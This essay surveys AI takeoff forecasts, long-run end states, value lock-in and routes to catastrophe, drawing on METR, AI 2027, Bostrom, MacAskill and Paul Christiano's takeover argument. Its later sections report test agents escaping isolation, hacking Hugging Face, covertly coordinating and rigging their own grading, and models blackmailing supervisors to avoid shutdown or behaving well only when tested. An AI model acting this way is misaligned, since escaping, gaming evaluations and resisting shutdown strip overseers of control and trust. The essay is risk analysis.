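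Anthropic's redactions make all this harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company told METR it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this leaves others less able to check the work. The reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also fair if the missing evidence would help others go faster, because publishing it could then make the danger worse.

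AI is very probably speeding up research at one leading company. But this doesn't show that the speedup is feeding itself, because a company's models could double its speed this year and add nothing further next year. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

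### A fast storyline and a slow one

The best-known fast storyline is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. In the story, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and almost fully automates coding a year later. China steals the leading American company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. Over the course of 2027, the company's AI advances from automating coding to superintelligence, and its developers notice signs that it is misaligned. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and things turn out well, partly through luck.

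The story's speed depends on three assumptions. The first is that AI in 2025 mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks, and that more training would supply it. The second is that automated coding would lead to automated research within months, without experiments or chips becoming bottlenecks. The third is that governments and companies would not deliberately hold the technology back for long.

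AI Futures Project checked its own predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Company revenue was slightly ahead of the predictions, but benchmark scores and the help AI gave to researchers were behind. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's findings to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and put that measure five months ahead of the story.

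People grading their own predictions have many choices to make. In the first grading, averaging over individual predictions gave a pace multiplier of 75 percent instead of 65, partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The task-horizon prediction was about right if judged by the intended curve, but about 50 percent too fast if judged by the one the authors plotted wrongly in 2025. Using a single pace multiplier also means assuming that events are following the story at a different speed, but some have gone differently. By August, China had not merged its AI companies' efforts, although the story has it doing so in mid-2026.

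The fast storyline would be less plausible if, for example, a company automated nearly all of its coding but its research sped up only slightly because it was waiting for chips, or if ECI scores kept rising while AI's contribution to research levelled off. The authors expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the slow view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that improving AI methods, turning them into useful products and spreading those products through the economy each have their own speed limit. Factory owners took nearly forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings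 and the way people worked. Hospitals, banks and courts have stronger reasons to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can ruin people. On this view, a model that passes an exam for doctors is still a long way from practising medicine, and much of what it lacks can be learned only by using AI in real hospitals.

The slow storyline assumes that AI can't skip these stages and that people will keep control of important decisions as the technology spreads. Business surveys support it so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Evidence against the slow storyline would include a sudden jump in national productivity, or companies and governments handing consequential, hard-to-check work to AI within months of a model's release and removing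 the people who check it. Even stronger evidence would be AI becoming good at such work without first practising on it. In a blog post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptic of the fast story predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. That prediction is easier to check, and METR's findings already make it look doubtful.

The two storylines are more compatible than they appear. A company can speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals to change, because that research happens within the company. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could accelerate in a narrow set of skills, such as optimising code, while barely affecting the wider economy. For a year or two, Kokotajlo's account of the laboratory and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy could both be right. They differ on whether the narrow skills eventually lead to broad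 ones. If they do, slow adoption by hospitals and courts offers little protection, because the danger in the fast storyline comes from a system that its developer has already built.

### Vivid stories and their probability

Each detail added to a storyline lowers its probability, but readers tend to forget this when the details are convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. On average the second group gave the higher figure, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

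Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers knew many of the scenario's details were unlikely. They wanted to be as detailed as they could while staying plausible. For example, they had to choose a goal for the misaligned AI, so they had it come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

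Critics who dismiss the whole story for this reason are also mistaken, because a detail matters only if the outcome depends on it. If the AI had a different unintended goal, the story could end in much the same way, and the probabilities of all those variants add up. The theft of the model also matters less than it seems. The writers used it to bring the competitors closer together, but their own grading found that the leading American companies were already within about two months of each other, not the three to nine months in the story. The fast research loop does matter, because without it there is no superintelligence in 2027, so any doubts about the loop apply equally to the ending.

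Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a likely story. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it doesn't happen in two years is 0.97^24, or about 48 percent. Many other extraordinary events could also happen, so a story with no surprises is less likely than one with at least one, even though any particular surprise the writer picks will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more surprises.

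*AI as Normal Technology* largely avoids the problem because it describes a trajectory and makes few dated predictions, so it is more likely to be correct and harder to disprove.

### Current timelines

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to the next century, and much of the spread comes from forecasts using different milestones. The AI Futures Project defines two of them. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

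| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey, as given by Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | 50 percent by 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 50 percent by 2116 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60 percent by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
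| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

The survey is the broadest and oldest of these sources, and its respondents had seen none of the evidence from 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that its date for the same milestone can also move by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded. They put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

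The November estimates from the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they are forecasts of what is technically possible and would be too early if governments or companies intervened. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the group now believes had happened by November. The group responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that match that speed-up. Those give a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations of recent trends give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group has not worked out why the model was wrong, so it could be wrong again, in either direction.

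Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects human-level AI to arrive late may predict the same rise in benchmark scores as everyone else, but consider those scores weaker evidence of real ability. Faster benchmark progress would not change that person's mind, but a trial showing that AI finishes real research sooner might.

The recent convergence of forecasts on 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because several forecasters moved their dates after reading the same METR report, which covered one company and lacked most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

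## Where the world could settle in the long run

Knowing exactly when superintelligence would arrive would not be enough to predict what kind of world follows. Humanity could die out, become rich, or be ruled by a dictator or by an AI that looks after people well. The British and OECD scenarios stop at 2030, so most of the thinking about later centuries comes from philosophers, physicists and economists, who list possible long-run states of the world and argue about which would last.

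### What the main classifications sort by

The broadest classification covers any long-term path for civilisation, with or without AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published it with 13 co-authors in the 2019 paper "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization". On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays about the same. On a catastrophe trajectory it collapses, on a technological transformation trajectory radical technology changes it fundamentally, and on an astronomical trajectory it expands beyond Earth. These types describe a civilisation's scale and form, but not who governs it or whether its people enjoy their lives, so an empire that tortures its subjects on a thousand planets is the same type as a free federation of that size. The paper also finds that status quo trajectories are unlikely to last. If so, the world will probably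 change even if nobody sets out to change it.

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified only the bad outcomes. He judged them against technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation can control nature and produce goods about as well as is feasible.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
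- In flawed realisation, it gets there, but in a form that is very bad and beyond repair.
- In subsequent ruination, it gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Applying Bostrom's classes requires a value judgement, because nobody can say that a world falls far short of humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential was.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. Most differ in who is in control and how people fare. In some, people share the world with uploads, which are human minds running on computers.

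| Outcome | Who holds control | How people fare |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | No single party; property rights keep the peace | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist |
| Egalitarian Utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads, without private property | Peace and a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI, openly | Strict rules, which most people welcome |
| Protector God | An AI, in hiding | Happy, and convinced that they run their own lives |
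| Gatekeeper | An AI that acts only to stop another superintelligence | Plenty of robot helpers, but no further progress |
| Enslaved God | The people who confine the AI | Well or badly, depending on those people |
| Zookeeper | An AI | A few survive and feel like zoo animals |
| Conquerors | An AI | Dead |
| Descendants | AIs | They die out, proud of their successors |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | Under constant watch |
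| Reversion | People who have given up modern technology | They live much as the Amish do |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | Dead from another cause, such as nuclear war |

In this list, how much control people have does not determine how well they live. In Protector God people have lost control and are happy, while in Enslaved God some people have total control and everyone else's welfare depends on whether those people are decent. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, groups the twelve scenarios under peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Tegmark asked people online to vote for the outcome they preferred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*.

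A chart in Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 34 AI futures by how much control people keep and how well they live. Its makers conclude that most of these futures involve surrendering control. That is true of their list, but they chose the entries, and eight of the 34 are routes to an AI takeover.

### One actor in charge, or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a tyranny, an AI, an elected world government, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

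Whether one actor or many end up in charge matters because competition takes choices away from people. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that competitive pressure has shaped history far more than anyone's deliberate plans. Its best example is Japan, where the ruling class largely eliminated firearms and kept the samurai dominant for more than 200 years. Japan could do this only while no strong rival was near. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced the country to take up guns again, along with Western customs and institutions that its elite had not wanted.

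Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose ten countries all want human officers to decide when to fire. An army that leaves the decision to software reacts faster, so one country switches, and the other nine follow because they fear losing a war. All ten end up with an arrangement that none of them wanted. In *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, Clarke (2022) uses the term "value erosion" for the general case, in which competition leaves humanity essentially powerless although it never explicitly hands control to AI. A singleton could forbid the switch, and so could a treaty that all ten trusted. Clarke and Whittlestone think AI might help with such a treaty by making promises more credible.

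Having many actors does not guarantee competition, however. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a world in which defence is much easier than attack, so conquest stops and whoever holds territory can keep it. He suggests that star systems might be like this. If so, the rule for allocating them, such as first come, first served or an auction, could fix the distribution of power indefinitely. A world of many powers can therefore become as resistant to change as a dictatorship, while a singleton can stay open to change if voters can remove its leaders or dissolve it.

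Clarke and Whittlestone describe one intermediate case, in which AI does nearly all the work and people can no longer earn much from their labour. The owners of the machines would then control the future, even if there were thousands of them and they agreed on little.

### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

Lock-in usually means that some state of the world has become practically impossible to change. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because it leaves out rulers who could change society but never choose to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a country could become dominant, change its system of government many times, and still have locked something in,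 because its rise ruled out most of the other futures.

Rulers have often tried to fix the future. They failed partly because they died, could not choose what the next generation would believe, and had to rely on officials who had ideas of their own. Inventions, disasters, revolts and foreign armies did the rest. MacAskill, who draws on Finnveden and his co-authors, describes how a government that dominated the world could use AGI to make a constitution last:

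1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control over the police and the army, which now consist of AIs and robots, and has them stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

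MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the US Constitution. He also imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need police if it could design the preferences of the people and AIs born under it, because they would sincerely support it.

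A ruler would not have to solve all of this at once. A government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years can use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of losing power keeps falling. The following figures are invented, but they show how much depends on this:

| Risk of falling | Chance of survival |
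|---|---|
| 5 percent in every decade | 0.6 percent over 1,000 years |
| 5 percent in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 60 percent over the first 10,230 years |
| As above, but the risk also halves each period | 90 percent, forever |

The first regime has a probability of about 0.006 (0.95^100) of lasting a hundred decades. The second has to get through only ten periods in 10,230 years, so its probability of lasting that long is about 0.6 (0.95^10), though it too will eventually fall. Only the third has a good chance of never falling. For a regime to last forever, the mechanisms on MacAskill's list would have to reduce every source of danger to it, because even a small yearly risk that never goes away will eventually end it.

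### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The economist Robin Hanson, one of Baum's co-authors, doubts that the risks would fall that far. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it rots because it stops fitting the systems around it, and programmers have to keep changing it.

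A stored original protects well against copying errors, but less well against changes in the world. An AGI trained on a constitution today would have to apply it to disputes, technologies and kinds of beings that the drafters never imagined. Even if the AGI copied the founders' judgement perfectly, it could produce results they would have hated, or rule badly enough to weaken the regime.

The first of MacAskill's four steps also assumes that the government can give an AGI exactly the goal it wants. Clarke and Whittlestone note that AI systems, unlike people, can reliably pursue the same goals for a very long time. But in the same survey they say that nobody yet has a method for making systems reliably do what their designers intend. Until someone does, a dictator who tries to make his rule permanent with an AGI risks preserving the AGI's goals instead of his own.

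Hanson also objects that many immortal powers could go on competing. He thinks one power would gain the whole world only in a very fast takeoff, in which a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill thinks a dominant country or alliance is fairly likely, because even a small lead could become decisive in an intelligence explosion. This disagreement depends largely on whether the research loop can sustain itself, which the evidence from 2026 does not settle. Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the claim that such a regime could last forever, but it would be little help to people living under it.

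The values of people in power can also change. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reconsider or give up power. He worries more about technology that would let people edit their own minds, because a zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his faith. Most people might refuse, but the people in charge could still lock in their values by doing it themselves.

MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is unusually easy to shape at present, that people can shape future values at all, and that history tends to go from flexible to rigid. MacAskill admits that societies have changed constantly, but replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles. In his argument, society would settle at technological maturity,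 after which no new inventions would upset the order, though nobody knows how far away that is.

One of his examples supports the more limited claim that medieval rulers could permanently destroy an alternative but could not keep the winning side unchanged. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The Catholic Church has since changed in ways that would surprise Innocent III.

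Even some people whose arguments rely on lock-in are unsure about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill's estimate is also more modest than his examples suggest. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, which would leave most of it undecided in 2100. There is a fairly strong case that AI would remove some old causes of political change, such as the deaths of rulers and the disloyalty of soldiers. Permanent lock-in would require removing all such causes, and the case for that is much weaker.

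### Six end states compared

The table covers six states the world could settle into. The last column assumes the state has been in place for some time.

| End state | Who holds control | How people fare | Whether it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | AI systems | Dead | Not for humans |
| Permanent dictatorship | One person or a small group | Badly for most, unless the regime designs them to be content | Hardly, once machines enforce it |
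| Comfortable world under AI | One AI | Well, by their own account | Only if the AI allows it |
| Runaway competition | Nobody | Perhaps well at first, then worse as rivalry uses up more resources | Yes, but only if nearly everyone agrees to stop |
| Enforced ban on advanced AI | A human surveillance state | Safe from superintelligence, but not free | Yes, while people still staff the state |
| Open society with safe AI | Many governments, firms and citizens | Mostly well, though unequally | Yes, including for the worse |

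Globaia describes the bad futures as the ones nobody can reverse. The table only partly supports this, since the comfortable world under AI is also very hard to reverse, and runaway competition is bad but might still end.

The open society looks best on all three counts, but because anything in it can change, somebody can use that freedom to end it. In his book, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps centuries long, in which people would debate values before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this requires locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to restrain all competitors for centuries would itself be a likely cause of the permanent freeze MacAskill fears. The danger would be smaller if several powers enforced the rules on each other, but they would have to trust each other, which is hard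 in an arms race.

### Where the classifications disagree

The classifications disagree most about a comfortable world run by AI, where people are healthy and rich, an AI makes every important decision, and most people are glad of it. Baum's group would file this under technological transformation, or under astronomical trajectories if the AI also settles space, and neither category implies that the outcome is good or bad. Tegmark's version is the Benevolent Dictator, which belongs with peaceful coexistence. On Globaia's chart, this world would be high on wellbeing and low on control. By the usual definition, it is a clear case of disempowerment, since people have lost meaningful influence over the future.

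On Bostrom's scheme, whether this future is a catastrophe depends on what human potential includes. Someone who thinks that a good future consists of good experiences might see no catastrophe. Someone who thinks that people must govern themselves would call it a flawed realisation. The philosopher Toby Ord divides dystopias into those that a few people enforce on the rest, those that nobody wants and those that people do want. Clarke applies these classes to AI. In the last one he puts what he calls a "lame" future, in which people lock in poor choices and never find out how much better things could have been. The inhabitants' satisfaction can't settle the matter, because they would be satisfied whether or not they were missing something better. Most of the objection would disappear if they could dismiss the AI after changing their minds.

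Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation covers very different worlds that block advanced technology. 1984, Gatekeeper and Reversion would all count if they lasted, because none of them reaches technological maturity, but 1984 has secret police, Gatekeeper has helpful robots and Reversion has farms. In Baum's terms, 1984 is closest to a status quo trajectory. His group expects such trajectories to be unstable, though a surveillance state that could use loyal machines to keep itself in place would be an exception.

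The classifications even differ on extinction. In Tegmark's Descendants, humans die out and leave a flourishing civilisation of AIs. Bostrom's paper defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the AIs might count as its continuation, and he could class the outcome as a success or as a flawed realisation, depending on what their lives are worth. MacAskill adds that human extinction by other means might not leave our part of the universe empty. He puts the chance that another species eventually builds a civilisation at more than 50 percent if most other mammals survive, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region at around 50 percent. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has seen intelligence evolve twice. If both chances were one half and independent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. In the rest, the loss would depend on how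 the civilisation that settled there compared with the one that humans would have built.

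## How a catastrophe could come about

Anyone who fears one of these end states has to explain how the world would get there. Most explanations are causal chains, in which each event makes the next one possible, so the explanation fails if any link does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the last link, from terrible damage to existential catastrophe, needs its own argument. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, so the explanation also has to show why any survivors couldn't rebuild.

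AIxrisks, a systematic review from November 2026, screened 3,184 documents and kept only the 58 that described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a locked-in dystopia. According to РБК-Украина's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, the review found 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight families under three headings.

| Heading | Families |
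|---|---|
| AI gradually takes control of the future | One uncontrolled system seizes power; several independent systems do; a coordinated group of AIs does; people hand over authority bit by bit |
| Power ends up with a few people | A totalitarian regime uses AI; job losses deepen economic inequality |
| AI makes people more destructive | Inventions with fatal consequences; automated war |

The researchers warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not measure how likely that family is, and that the list is incomplete. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project page by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute that appears to describe the same review, reports that the team drew its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work. Many people there already worry about takeover, so it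 should be well represented, which is another reason to be cautious about the counts. Still, the literature has grown since an earlier review, summarised in MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which covered only 16 articles.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, so it leaves out a permanent dictatorship. Critch and Tsimerman don't claim that any of these events is inevitable, and they hope that describing them in public will build support for preventing them.

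### Takeover by misaligned AI

Paul Christiano gave a detailed account of this route in the Hinton Lectures, three evening talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made modern chatbots possible, and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself.

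Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. In the version of the lectures that Rob Wiblin published on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano adds that many people would probably die during the transition, or soon afterwards if nobody kept the environment habitable. His definition of a takeover doesn't require any deaths, though. He thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years.

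His argument requires five things to be true:

1. Developers train AI systems to get high scores, and some systems learn to get them in ways nobody intended.
2. Developers cannot reliably detect or correct this.
3. Some of these systems come to treat human control as an obstacle.
4. They become capable of overpowering the institutions that control them.
5. Nobody stops them in time or takes control back afterwards.

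Someone who doubts the conclusion can look for a step in the argument that fails. *AI Survival Stories* (Herman Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. Very powerful systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably find and disable the systems whose goals do.

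### What happened at Hugging Face

Christiano's main evidence for the early links is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing new models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found that cheating was the quickest way to finish, and that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was assessing them. Within a week they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal system and begun giving themselves high marks. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly unable to contact one another, had exchanged more than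 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents pursued something other than what OpenAI wanted, coordinated, hid their cheating and gained control of the system that was judging them. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of his lectures, two main escalations were missing. The agents did not come to see humans as obstacles, and they did not aim to take over completely.

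Those two differences matter a great deal. An agent that wants a high mark can stop once it has one. For the same behaviour to become a takeover, the agent would need a more open-ended goal, or it would have to work out that its mark is safe only while nobody can change it. Christiano expects that in the same sort of failure, the AI systems of 2028 might identify humans as the most likely source of interference and prefer them to be distracted, or to depend on systems that the AI had already compromised. The events of July only partly support this prediction about how more capable systems would reason.

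Other evidence on this link comes mostly from staged tests. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. These tests show that current models can do this, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, the security consultant Daryl Flack warns against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that systems are about to escape human control. His warning applies less well to the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part in a test.

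In the Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doomsaying raise a different objection. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and treat the deception and hacking as learned tactics. They may well be right, but learned tactics can do the same damage as chosen ones, and they themselves accept that software need not be autonomous to do terrible harm. The objection is stronger against the third link, because a system that has learned tricks for passing tests may have no wider aims to defend.

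Commenting on a later interview, Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. If agents now behave as Christiano expected, this counts in his favour. But his expectations also made him more likely than most people to see the beginnings of a takeover in an incident that has other explanations.

### Whether intelligence becomes power

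Many sceptics would accept that AI systems sometimes misbehave but dispute the fourth link. They argue that very clever people rarely rule countries, that plans need money, materials, allies and time, and that clever plans go wrong because of facts that nobody could have deduced. Mark Molyneux, an executive at the data-protection company Commvault, tells ITPro that an AI agent cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because physical controls stand between generating an instruction and carrying it out.

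Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, that human ability is not a limit for AI. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. This is good evidence that progress need not slow down at the human level. It is weaker evidence that AI could seize power, because a Go program can practice by playing millions of games against itself under the exact rules of the real game, and a coup can't be practiced that way.

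Christiano's scenario depends less on exceptional intelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* reports his view that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him saying that such a system could also recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. In his example, reported by El Diario de Sonora, an AI takes over one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and gains human supporters as it grows.

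How much power people voluntarily hand over probably matters more than how clever the systems are. Another executive whom ITPro interviewed complains that companies already give software agents real credentials and authority, and let them read emails and websites that almost anyone can write to. An AI that runs a firm's payments and purchasing can spend the firm's money without breaking into anything. Physical controls still protect well where people keep them separate from the software, as they do for nuclear weapons, but poorly where a person approves whatever the software recommends.

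It is also unclear whether a system trained on computers could cope with messy situations outside them. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that left humans little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Nobody has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely.

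### Whether institutions would respond

The sceptic next argues that people would notice and intervene. The July incident supports both sides, because OpenAI did respond but was slow to identify its own agents. According to its technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them, and METR and others investigated. ITPro reports that at the end of September OpenAI also scrapped its plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had become harder to monitor.

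Christiano doubts that institutions would do as well against a more capable system. He points out that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so an evaluator may see only good conduct. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He expects an AI in a real conflict to spread confusion about what is happening. If a government ordered data centres to close, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control, or whether the government or a technology company was misusing it. Switching the systems off would also put a country or company at a disadvantage if its rivals kept theirs running.

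How well institutions would cope depends largely on whether failures grow gradually. If each incident is somewhat worse than the last and months pass between them, companies and governments can learn from each one. But if capabilities jump between incidents, the first serious failure might be irreversible. The evidence from 2026 does not show which is more likely. Institutions also have to act on what they learn. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Christiano says that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

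### Gradual disempowerment through delegation

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how a catastrophe could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, whereas a takeover requires systems that work against people. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song spreads only if people like it enough to sing it. If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people.

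A government could come to neglect its citizens without any official planning it. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because it needs what they earn. Suppose AI then takes over nearly all the work, and the revenue comes instead from a dozen companies that own data centres. The government can now neglect its citizens without losing income, and if machines also do the policing, it can ignore their protests.

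The chain needs four links:

1. AI does most work better or more cheaply than people, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
2. As people become less necessary, their influence over institutions shrinks.
3. The institutions that remain responsive to people fail to correct the ones that don't.
4. People cannot take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. People who lose bargaining power as workers might protect themselves as voters, for example by taxing data centres. But the data centres' owners could spend some of their profits on lobbying, and AI systems might write most of what voters read.

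In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano supported the fourth link by asking whom people would delegate work to if they stopped delegating it to AI. A hospital that wants to remove AI from its radiology department needs radiologists, and there are none to hire if medical schools stopped training them fifteen years earlier. He also thought that, in a society where AI systems with aims of their own do almost all the work, those systems would probably get their way because they would greatly outnumber people.

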